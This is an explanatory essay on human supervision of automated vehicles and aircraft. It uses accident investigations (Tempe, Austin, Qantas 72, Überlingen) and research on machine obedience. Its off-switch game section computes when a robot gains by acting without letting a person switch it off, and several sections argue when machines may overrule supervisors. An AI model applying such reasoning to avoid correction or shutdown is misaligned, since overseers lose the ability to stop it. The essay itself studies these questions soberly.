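Only five of the 129 takeover studies used a real car. The UCLA volunteers were aged 19 to 39 and had just practised responding to the same warning. Correa-Jullian and colleagues caution against generalising from a convenience sample in a medium-fidelity simulator. A simulator also can't reproduce the fear of a real crash, which might make people react faster or freeze. Investigations of real accidents cover what the experiments leave out, but nobody controls the conditions, and investigators usually hear only about supervision that failed.

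### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving software, was on its second lap of a fixed route. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and an interior camera. The main times below come from its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The identification at 1.2 seconds comes from WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019), and the start of braking comes from PBL's comment on a system-safety mailing list, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident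 in Tempe*.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg |
| 1.2 | It identifies her as a bicycle moving into the car's path |
| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| About 0.2 | The car begins to brake |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software detected her more than four seconds before it recognised the danger. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. A program needs at least two positions and the time between them to predict where someone is walking, so the software repeatedly lost the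 evidence that she was crossing.

Uber had also programmed a pause called action suppression. When the software determined that a collision was imminent, it held back extreme braking and steering to reduce erratic behaviour, according to The Standard's *Software behind self-driving Uber crash didn't recognize jaywalkers*. Such a pause can be justified, since experimental software that brakes hard at every false alarm could cause rear-end crashes. In this crash, about a second passed before the car braked. PBL calls that braking emergency braking, which is hard to reconcile with NTSB's finding that the design ruled out emergency braking once a crash was unavoidable. Whichever account is right, 0.2 seconds of hard braking could have reduced the speed by only about 3 mph.

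The lost second mattered even though the car could no longer stop in time. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d reaches the end of that distance at speed

√(v² − 2ad)

At 45 mph, or 20.1 metres per second, the car was about 24 metres from Herzberg with 1.2 seconds left. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 18 mph. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the impact speed would have been higher than that, but probably well below 39 mph.

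Uber relied on the operator to make up for the missing braking. She was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. WUNC reports that Tempe police determined she had been watching a television programme, and prosecutors later charged her. Almost all of her delay came before she looked up, when nothing had alerted her to do so. She then began to steer in about a second, well under the average in the takeover studies.

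The Volvo came with its own forward-collision warning and automatic braking, either of which might have helped. Uber had turned them off, and IEEE Spectrum reports that the Volvo's radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors. PBL suggests that changing the radar frequencies would have been better. The NTSB found that turning the systems off without fully replacing them removed a layer of safety. After the crash, Uber made them available while its own software was driving.

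The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. It also faulted Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for failing to counter automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The operator neglected a duty she had accepted, but Uber had given her the kind of task that Bainbridge described 35 years earlier and had no adequate way to check that she was doing it.

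### Baltimore, 2024

On 7 August 2024, a 16-foot autonomous vessel under test struck a 27-foot rowing scull on the Patapsco River in Baltimore. The rower jumped into the water moments before the collision, which destroyed the scull. According to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*, the test required the crew to disable the vessel's anti-collision system. A reduced crew was watching from another boat just north of the collision site.

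Engineers may have good reasons to test a vessel with collision avoidance turned off, for example to see how the rest of the software steers. But the people watching then have to prevent collisions themselves, and in this case there were fewer of them than usual.

They were also badly placed to spot a collision course. Sailors usually can by watching the compass direction of an approaching boat. If the direction stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two boats will meet. This check works only from one of those two boats. The crew of a third boat must estimate both courses and speeds by eye. The rower was no better placed, because scull rowers face backwards.

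The testers in Baltimore and at Uber both switched off an automatic protection and relied on a person instead. They could have let it sound an alarm without controlling the steering or brakes. The alarm would have given the supervisors a reason to look up without interfering with the test, although Uber would still have had to deal with its radar problem.

### Austin, 2026

A supervisor can also be alert, respond in time and give the wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

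Three other vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, without a crash.

The car asked a person with authority to answer and acted on the answer, so this was neither overreach nor non-execution. NTSB doesn't explain the agent's mistake in its preliminary account of 3 March 2026. The agent may have misread the picture, received a poor one or been influenced by the other drivers passing the bus. The software apparently had some evidence that it should wait, since the car had already stopped.

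Austin's school district had been reporting such violations for months. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that Texas officials had counted at least 19 violations by then, including five in November after an earlier software update. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law, and the company refused.

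Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, makes a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's record of passing school buses may be ten times worse than that of human drivers. Human drivers do this too, including those of the six vehicles on East Oltorf Street. Koopman adds that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. Other cities may have similar violations that nobody records. The December recall concerned software that drove on after stopping, while the January violation followed a human answer, so fixing the software alone would not necessarily have prevented it.

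### When many vehicles ask at once

The agent in Novi was dealing with one car, but the San Francisco power outage of December 2025 stopped many. In an outage, traffic lights go dark across whole districts, and any car that cannot determine how to cross a dark junction may need an answer from an agent.

Two months later, Waymo told Senator Markey that it had about 70 agents for more than 3,000 cars. That would be enough only if the cars requested help at different times. If each car requested help once an hour and each answer took 30 seconds (both invented figures), the fleet would send about 50 requests a minute and the agents could answer 140, so a car would rarely wait.

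Now suppose that 600 cars are in a district without power, and that each reaches a new dark junction two minutes after leaving the last one. Even if the agents do nothing else, they can still answer only 140 requests a minute. If N is the number of cars, C the number of answers per minute, D the driving time between junctions and S the time an answer takes, the average wait is

W = N/C − D − S

once the agents are fully occupied. Here this is 600/140 − 2 − 0.5, or about 1.8 minutes at every junction. If the confusion in the streets doubles the time per answer to a minute, the agents can answer only 70 requests a minute and the wait rises to about 5.6 minutes. Doubling the work has roughly tripled the delay. The real delay could be longer still, since a car that has its answer may be unable to move because another robotaxi is in the way.

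Woods and Sarter call this kind of problem the escalation principle. The worse a situation becomes, the more information people have to process, and if the machine adds to their work, it does so when they are least able to handle more. Bogg and Birrell's participants had an easier job than Waymo's agents in one respect, because they only had to spot a stuck car and pass it to someone else. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish how many cars one person can help at the same time, only how many she can watch.

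Hiring enough agents for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time, and they would lose practice, as Bainbridge described. A company would do better to reduce the number of questions agents have to answer. Its software could treat a junction where the traffic lights are out as an all-way stop, as California drivers must, without an agent's input. One agent could also confirm an outage for every car in a district. That would be far quicker, but a wrong answer would affect hundreds of cars, so the company should have a second person check it.

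### Time, information and a question people can answer

Some events happen too fast for a remote supervisor to help. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo told reporters that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and NTSB and NHTSA are investigating. Whatever they conclude about the car's speed near a school, a remote supervisor could not have braked in time. Supervisors can help when the vehicle can wait safely for them, as the stopped car in Austin could.

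Supervisors also need to see more than video. A useful display would show the vehicle's mode, what it has detected, why it has stopped and what it will do after each answer they could give. In Austin, for example, the screen could have stated that answering "No" would send the car past the bus. Participants in Bogg and Birrell's study asked for updates on passengers getting in and out, which was when they made most of their needless interventions. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it.

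The wording of the Austin question made a mistake easier because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could have meant that either condition was false. A better prompt would ask about the lights and the stop arms separately and let the agent answer "can't tell". It would also show a few seconds of video, because a still picture can catch a flashing light while it is off.

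The software should then weigh the answer against what it has already detected. Suppose the car is 90% confident that the signals are active, and agents give the wrong answer 5% of the time in either direction (both figures invented). After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

A one-in-three chance that children are boarding is far too high for the car to keep driving. If a second agent independently answers "No" as well, the chance falls to about 2%. Two agents looking at the same blurred picture would often make the same mistake, so the second should see a view from a different camera or a later moment. The bus may well finish loading and switch off its lights while the car waits for the second answer.

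## When should the machine refuse or overrule its supervisor?

The robotaxi in Austin stopped for the school bus, then drove past it because a remote agent gave the wrong answer. Waymo's software can reject an agent's advice, and it should have done so here. Cases like this are the best argument for letting a machine act against a person's instructions, since the machine may have better information or be able to act when the person can't. But machines make mistakes too, and a supervisor can't correct a machine that can overrule her.

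Refusing an order is usually less risky than overruling a person. A shuttle bus that refuses to pull forward stays where it is, and the operator can look again. When an aircraft overrules its pilot, it changes its path, and the pilot may have only seconds to reverse a mistake.

### When the person cannot act in time

Toshiyuki Inagaki's paper with Sheridan questioned the rule that a human must always have final authority. Inagaki argues that authority may pass to the machine when the person cannot act in time, because otherwise nobody would make the decision. The machine may also have to start the transfer itself, since an unconscious pilot can't hand over the controls.

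The US Air Force has applied this idea to the F-16 fighter, whose pilots can black out in hard turns or lose track of which way is up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the jet's position with a digital terrain map. If it predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the jet upright and pulls up, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

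The software has to start while there is still enough height to recover. A rough estimate of the height a diving jet needs is

h = v²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g) + v t sin γ

where v is its speed, γ the angle of the dive, n the strength of the pull-up in multiples of gravity (g), and t the time it takes to roll upright. Suppose a jet is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second, needs one second to roll and then pulls up at 5 g (all invented figures). It loses about 140 metres in the roll and 300 in the pull-up, so the software must act at about 440 metres or higher. An alarm that left the recovery to a pilot who needed three seconds to react would have to sound at about 860 metres.

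Fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose, so an early pull-up would often interrupt a manoeuvre they intended. Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Waiting until the last moment also gives the software better evidence about whether to intervene. A pilot who meant to recover would normally have started by then, so if the jet is still diving, the pilot probably can't recover or doesn't know she needs to.

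The pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog, so an alert pilot keeps final authority. If the system takes control from a pilot who has blacked out, she loses only control she could not have used.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart and would almost certainly have died without the system. In the F-22 case, the pilot had become disoriented over Alaska. The evidence that the system saved the pilot is stronger for the two who were unconscious, because a disoriented pilot might have recovered without help.

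The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. If both of its percentages are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. This estimate rests on the developer's own figures, and a full assessment would also need to include how often the system pulled up unnecessarily. But the saves are hard to dismiss. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two more F-16 pilots died in such crashes in the last two months of 2014, while the Air Force was still installing the software.

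### Protection from a stall that was not happening

The Airbus A330 airliner has software with a similar purpose, called flight-envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within the range of speeds and angles at which it can fly safely. If the angle of attack rises so far that the wing might stall, the flight control computers push the nose down, even if the pilot is pulling back on the sidestick.

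On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the cause to one of the aircraft's three air data units, which had begun sending false readings in short spikes. The captain immediately pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before he returned it to cruising altitude, and less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less severely. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many because they weren't wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling.

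Unlike MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, the A330's computers compared three readings of the angle of attack. Normally they used the average of the first two. If either differed too much from the middle value of the three, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds instead, and if the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with the third. A short spike followed by another 1.2 seconds after the first began could therefore pass both checks. The investigators could reproduce the first dive with a false reading of 50.6 degrees and a true one of 2.3:

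(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees

At 26 degrees, two protective functions responded together. One moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4 degrees, and the other moved them by 6.

Using the middle value from the three sensors would have excluded the spike. Airbus had avoided that method because two of the sensors were close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct sensor on the left. But Airbus's reviews, simulations and safety assessment had not found the weakness in its own method that affected this flight.

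The protection also acted without any sign that the captain was failing to act. He had been flying by hand for most of the previous two minutes, and when he noticed that his own display was fluctuating, he had switched to the standby instruments and the first officer's display. The computers were still using the bad data he had stopped relying on, and they had the authority to overrule him.

The consequences could have been much worse, but the nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, and Airbus had restricted the protection near the ground, where a dive would be most dangerous. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours, and judged the failure rare enough to meet the certification requirement for its severity. The flight is therefore a better argument for checking the data before the protection acts than for removing envelope protection,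 for which it is weak evidence, particularly since the stalls that the protection prevents rarely make the news. Airbus redesigned the software so that false data from any one unit can't affect it, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2011).

### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Each had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft with TCAS are on a collision course, the systems give them opposite instructions. TCAS doesn't move the controls, so its instructions take effect only if the pilots follow them.

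The timings come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a command to climb to the Tupolev's crew and a command to descend to the Boeing's. The Boeing descended. In the Tupolev, a pilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order, and both aircraft continued to descend until they collided.

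The controller's order was late, but it was not necessarily the wrong one. BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The outcome depended on the combination of instructions the crews followed:

| Tupolev | Boeing | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Descends, following the controller | Stays level, with no TCAS advice | They miss |
| Climbs, following TCAS | Descends, following TCAS | They miss |
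| Descends, following the controller | Descends, following TCAS | They collide |

The crews needed a shared rule for whether to follow the controller or TCAS, but they didn't have one. BFU found the international and national rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions.

BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so is too dangerous. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, gives TCAS precedence over everything except basic dangers such as hitting terrain. Giving TCAS this priority is sensible because it coordinates the two aircraft, and pilots have no time to judge whether TCAS or the controller has better information.

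The controller was in a poor position to judge that night. He was working alone at two workstations. Maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. His main telephone lines were also down, and a controller in Karlsruhe who noticed the danger could not reach him. He didn't know what TCAS had told the crews. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but he missed the message because another aircraft was calling him. BFU recommended developing an automatic link to send TCAS instructions to controllers, so that they would know when a pilot had reason to disregard the controller's orders.

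### Grounds for refusing an order

TCAS takes precedence only in one kind of emergency. A robot that takes orders all day needs more general grounds for refusing them. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, who study robots that take spoken instructions, propose conditions that a robot should check before it accepts one. Four of them apply readily to a shuttle bus:

- **knowledge:** does it know how to do what the order asks?
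- **capacity:** is it physically able to do so now?
- **role:** is the person entitled to give this order?
- **permission:** would carrying it out break a rule?

The bus might fail the knowledge check if someone names a stop that isn't on its map, and the capacity check if its battery is nearly empty. It should fail the role check if a passer-by tells it to open its doors, and the permission check if its own operator sends it down a closed street. The reason for a refusal matters because each calls for a different response. An operator can correct the name of a stop, but if the battery is nearly empty, repeating the order won't help and the operator can send another bus instead.

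Refusals on these grounds mostly protect the supervisor's authority. The role check keeps strangers from giving orders, and the permission check enforces limits that a supervisor set earlier. None of the four requires the bus to decide that it understands the operator's interests better than she does. But they depend on correct facts, so a bus with an out-of-date map could refuse to use a street that reopened that morning.

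Alexandra Coman and David Aha have studied agents that may object to what people ask of them. Instead of obeying or refusing outright, a machine could report the conflict and wait for its supervisor to confirm or change the order. The Waymo in Austin could have done this by showing its supervisor the bus's extended stop arms. An objection should include the evidence behind it, because a supervisor who sees nothing new may repeat the order, as the controller did before the Überlingen collision.

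### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to work out when a machine benefits from letting a person stop it. In the game, a robot is supposed to do what is best for a human but is uncertain how good an action would be for her. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to decide whether to switch it off.

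Suppose a delivery drone is about to land in a garden. With probability 0.9 the landing is worth +10, and with probability 0.1 it is worth −20, perhaps because there is netting over the lawn that the drone can't recognise. If the drone lands without asking, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

A perfect supervisor would allow the good landings and stop the bad ones, which would then be worth 0:

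0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting for her is worth 2 points more, even though the drone is 90% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a robot never gains by disabling its off switch if the human always decides correctly. If the robot also thinks its action could be either good or bad for the human, it does strictly better by leaving the switch alone.

Real supervisors make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the landing is good or bad, the expected value of waiting is

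0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e

This falls below 7 once e exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18, and the drone then does better by landing without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child a big red off switch. Their own model of human error is more favorable to people than a single error rate, because it assumes that they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

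The drone's confidence matters as much as the supervisor's skill. If q is the probability that an action is bad, b the gain if it is good and c the loss if it is bad, waiting is better as long as

e < qc / (qc + (1 − q)b)

With q at 0.1, this gives the same limit of 0.18. If the drone estimates a 1% chance of a bad landing, the limit drops to about 0.02, and the drone should ignore even a supervisor who is wrong one time in 40. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same effect, in which a robot that is too certain of what an irrational human wants has less reason to let her switch it off.

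Designers could make the drone less certain, but a drone that is unsure about everything would ask before every landing and be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the best level of uncertainty was the one the evidence justified.

The game also leaves out the harm from waiting. If a delay reduces the value of waiting by k, that value becomes 9 − 11e − k, so once k exceeds 2, the machine shouldn't wait even for a perfect supervisor. This puts Inagaki's argument in numerical terms. k is large for an F-16 about to hit a mountain, because it includes the pilot's life, and small for a car stopped beside a school bus, which loses only a few seconds.

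### When the machine's model is wrong

All these calculations use the machine's own estimates. Suppose the true chance of a bad landing is 10% but the drone's software puts it at 1%, and the supervisor errs 5% of the time. The software calculates that landing without asking is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.4, so it lands. At the true 10% chance, landing is worth 7 and waiting is worth 8.45, so the drone should have waited. It lands without asking because it underestimates the risk, which is the same error that makes it need a supervisor.

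Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, examined this problem in a model where a robot learns a person's preferences from her orders. They first proved that the robot can do better than one that follows every order if the person sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model of her is right. As it learns more, it obeys less, and eventually it obeys only when her order is the best choice.

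They then ran simulations in which the robot had the wrong model of what the person cared about. When the model lacked features that mattered to her, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

When a machine's software leaves out a feature that matters to the supervisor, it disobeys sensible orders because they look like mistakes. Say a drone's software compares routes only by length, travel time and wind, and the northern route is better on all three. The operator orders the southern route because children are having a sports day under the northern one. No weighting of length, time and wind makes her choice the best, so the software rejects it as an error and the drone flies over the children. The software might have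 obeyed if it had included an extra feature to represent reasons missing from its model.

When a machine's calculations disagree with an order, either the supervisor is wrong or the software lacks something she knows. The software may be unable to distinguish the two, which weakens the case for overruling people. Milli and colleagues suggest a test in which the robot obeys an initial set of orders and checks whether its model could explain each one as a sensible choice. If the model fails too often, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In their simulations, a robot that ran this test on ten orders did better than one without the test when its model was missing features, and no worse when none were missing.

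The simulations used randomly generated choices and preferences, and no decision affected the next, so designers can't use them to determine how often a car should obey. The simulations also don't show that obedience is always safer. Milli and colleagues think a car should let its owner take over if it is driving too fast in snow, but should not let a child turn on manual driving by accident. They advise making robots err on the side of obedience for now, and letting them decide more for themselves as their models improve.

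### Conditions for overruling a person

Taken together, the accidents and the models suggest that a machine should overrule a person only if:

- she can't act before serious harm occurs
- the goal is one that any supervisor would share
- false data from a single source can't trigger the action
- the action is brief and limited, and she can cancel it if she is able to
- everyone who has to react to it knows the rule in advance

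Auto GCAS comes close to meeting all of them. No F-16 pilot wants to hit the ground, so the software doesn't have to infer the pilot's preferences and is unlikely to make the mistake that Milli and colleagues describe. The remaining uncertainty is in its data, since an error in the terrain map or the jet's position could cause a needless pull-up.

The protection on Qantas 72 also had a goal that every pilot shares, and a real stall can leave little time. It failed the condition about data but partly met the one about limits, which is why the captain could recover. TCAS had good data over Überlingen and gave instructions that would have worked, but the two crews followed different rules. A company that lets its vehicles ignore a remote operator could create the same problem if another company's vehicles, or the police, expect them to obey.

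Refusing to move needs less justification, at least where the vehicle can stop safely. Suppose a shuttle bus blocks an ambulance because its scanner has detected something that may be a child or only steam. The operator has time to act because the bus is standing still, so the software is justified in holding the brakes only until she has seen what the scanner detected and looked through another camera. If she still can't tell what it is, she can ask the ambulance crew to look in front of the bus.

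## How are orders and boundaries written so that software can follow them?

Software can keep a shuttle bus out of a closed street only if somebody has described the closure in a form the software can check. People rarely give orders in that form. Suppose a harbour authority tells an uncrewed boat to survey the harbour, stay out of the shipping channel, keep below 10 knots near swimmers and return if the link is lost. A human skipper would understand these orders at once, but for the boat's software, someone has to specify before departure where the channel begins, how close "near" is and how long a silence counts as a lost link.

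### Permissions, prohibitions and obligations

Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues at a Florida research institute, IHMC, developed a system called KAoS for writing such rules. A permission states what a program may do, a prohibition what it must not do, and an obligation what it must do, often only under some condition. A further kind of rule waives an obligation. The harbour orders could become:

| Order | Type | What the software checks |
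|---|---|---|
| Survey the harbour | Obligation | Every square of the marked area has a depth reading |
| Stay out of the shipping channel | Prohibition | The boat's position is never inside the channel's coordinates |
| Keep below 10 knots near swimmers | Prohibition | Speed never reaches 10 knots with a swimmer detected within 50 metres |
| Return if the link is lost | Obligation | After 60 seconds without a signal, the boat follows its stored route home |

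The 50 metres and 60 seconds are invented, and the harbour authority might have had other values in mind. The channel is part of the harbour, but the marked area has to leave it out, or the first two rules will conflict before the boat moves.

None of the four orders is a permission, so what the boat may do depends on the software's default. If the software forbids everything that no rule permits, the boat can't start its engine. If it permits everything that no rule forbids, the boat can start its engine while someone is still untying it, or head out to sea. The first default is safer, but it requires the supervisor to add a permission, such as "may use the engine inside the harbour once clear of the quay".

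KAoS keeps its rules separate from the programs they govern, so a supervisor can change a rule without rewriting the boat's code. This is one way to provide adjustable autonomy, in which how much a machine may decide for itself changes while it works. For example, the supervisor could let the boat choose the order of its survey lines on a quiet morning, then withdraw that permission when the ferries start running. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) says the main difficulty is knowing what to adjust and when, because it is hard to predict how one change will affect the whole system.

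### The return rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for conditions that have to hold at particular times. A first attempt at the return rule might be

G (L → F H)

L means "the link is lost" and H means "the boat is at its home berth". G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if, then", and F means "now or at some later moment". The whole formula means that whenever the link is lost, the boat must eventually get home.

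This version has no deadline, so a boat that has drifted for a week still hasn't broken it. It also lets the boat finish its survey before turning back. A better version is

G (L → (R U≤40 (H ∨ C)))

R means "the boat is following its stored route home", C means "a cancellation from the supervisor arrives", ∨ means "or", and U≤40 means "until, within 40 minutes". Whenever the link is lost, the boat must now follow its route home until it arrives or the supervisor cancels the return, and one of these must happen within 40 minutes.

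If the link comes back after five minutes, the boat keeps heading home until the supervisor tells it otherwise, just as a car with a HOLD state waits for the officer to release it. C must be true only at the moment a cancellation arrives, because if it stayed true, one cancellation would also cancel every later return.

Writing a rule in logic doesn't settle what its terms mean. A formula for the swimmer rule would include "speed below 10 knots", but a boat moving through the water at 8 knots with a 3-knot tide behind it is travelling at 11 knots over the ground. It approaches at 8 knots if the swimmer is drifting with the tide, and at 11 knots if the swimmer is holding on to a mooring buoy. The software could comply with one reading of the rule while breaking the other. Applying the limit to the higher of the two speeds would cover both swimmers.

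### When the only way home crosses the channel

Suppose the boat crossed a sandbank at high tide to reach its survey area, and the link drops at low tide, when the sandbank is too shallow to cross. The return rule requires the boat to head home, but the only remaining route crosses the shipping channel, which the channel rule forbids.

Before it puts rules into force, KAoS checks for pairs that apply to the same action and contradict each other. It could miss this pair, because "return home" and "enter the channel" are different actions that conflict only at low tide. A program would also need the chart and the tide table to find the conflict in advance. The number of pairs to check grows quickly, since n rules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 10 pairs for five rules and 780 for 40.

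A precedence rule can settle the conflict by ranking one rule above the other. The channel rule should rank higher here, because it only makes the boat wait a few hours for the tide, while the return rule would send it across the path of large ships when nobody can take control of it.

The ranking stops the boat from crossing but doesn't specify what it should do instead. The designers have to add an obligation to wait at a marked spot outside the channel, a permission to run the thrusters there to hold position, and a waiver of the 40-minute deadline. Settling one conflict therefore takes a precedence rule and three new rules, each of which could conflict with something else.

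Even then, the rules won't cover everything. While the boat waits, its camera might detect an overturned kayak in the channel with someone clinging to it. No rule mentions people in trouble, so the boat would keep holding its position.

### Vehicles that may change their own goals

Goal reasoning lets a vehicle respond to such surprises by changing its own goals. David Aha, who worked with Alexandra Coman on machines that object to orders, has also studied goal reasoning with colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory. In a typical design, the software compares what it expected with what it detects, looks for an explanation of any difference, proposes goals that fit the explanation and chooses one.

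The boat's software predicted empty water but detected a kayak. If it infers that someone is in trouble, it could propose approaching the person, sounding the horn or calling the coastguard on the marine radio, which doesn't depend on the lost link. But the inference may be wrong, and the object may be a floating log. Software that can replace its goals can also drop a valid order for a bad reason, as the recalled drone's planner did when it reloaded its old waypoints.

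Designers can limit this by listing the goals a vehicle may adopt. The harbour boat's list might include sounding the horn and calling the coastguard but leave out approaching a swimmer, because the propeller could injure them. Every prohibition would still apply, so the boat would call the coastguard from outside the channel. Designers could also require the supervisor's approval for certain goals, provided they decide what the boat should do when nobody answers. Each new goal also needs a condition for ending it, or the boat might still be sounding its horn after the coastguard has left.

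A short list will sometimes make the boat do too little, but this is usually safer than letting it pursue any goal its software can justify. The designers can add to the list after each case they failed to foresee.

### Calling a play

The harbour supervisor won't want to write orders in logic every morning. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, proposes that supervisors give orders the way a sports coach calls a play. The coach names a play the team has practised, and the players work out the details within it. The coach can be more specific when it matters.

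Miller distinguishes five ways to delegate, each with its own duty for the machine. The harbour examples are added here:

| The supervisor gives | Harbour example | The machine's duty |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Produce a depth map of the harbour | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | Run the northern lines, then the southern ones | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
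| A prohibition | Stay out of the channel | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
| A stipulation | Include the water around the fuel pier | Do it, or report that it can't |
| A policy | Complete coverage matters more than saving fuel | Get the best result by that measure |

The choice between a goal and a plan matters when something breaks. If the boat's depth sounder fails, the boat can still complete the plan by running every line, but it can't achieve the goal and has to report this. A policy doesn't require a report, because it only ranks outcomes as better or worse. A boundary written as a policy is therefore a preference that the software can trade off against other things.

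Miller describes a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft. An operator who selects the play "Airfield Denial" must also specify a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. She can stop there and let a planning program complete the rest, or also set the formation, the waypoints or an altitude limit. The program reports when it can't find a workable plan, for example because the target is too far away for the available fuel. In extreme cases, five selections were enough to produce a plan for several aircraft. The prototype handled only plans and stipulations, and its users planned missions before takeoff.

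The supervisor and the vehicle need the same understanding of what a play contains. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) argues that they need a shared model of the task, broken down into smaller and smaller steps, so that the supervisor can give an order at any level. Suppose the harbour supervisor thinks "survey" includes returning to the berth, but in the boat's model it ends with the last line. The boat will follow its model correctly and stay in the middle of the harbour when it finishes.

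### What each side must observe, predict and direct

A supervisor who calls a play still has to work with the vehicle while it carries out the play. Johnson and colleagues give designers three questions to ask about any shared task. Can each party observe what it needs to know about the other's state and the work? Can each predict the other's actions well enough to plan around them? Can each direct the other through orders, suggestions or warnings?

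To find where these matter, a designer breaks the task into steps and lists what each step requires. She rates how well one party can do each step alone and whether another could help, then swaps the roles and rates them again. The harbour boat can hold a straight line without help. It can usually detect swimmers, but would do so more reliably with a person watching the video. It cannot find out whether the owner of a yacht anchored on its survey line is about to leave, so a person has to ask.

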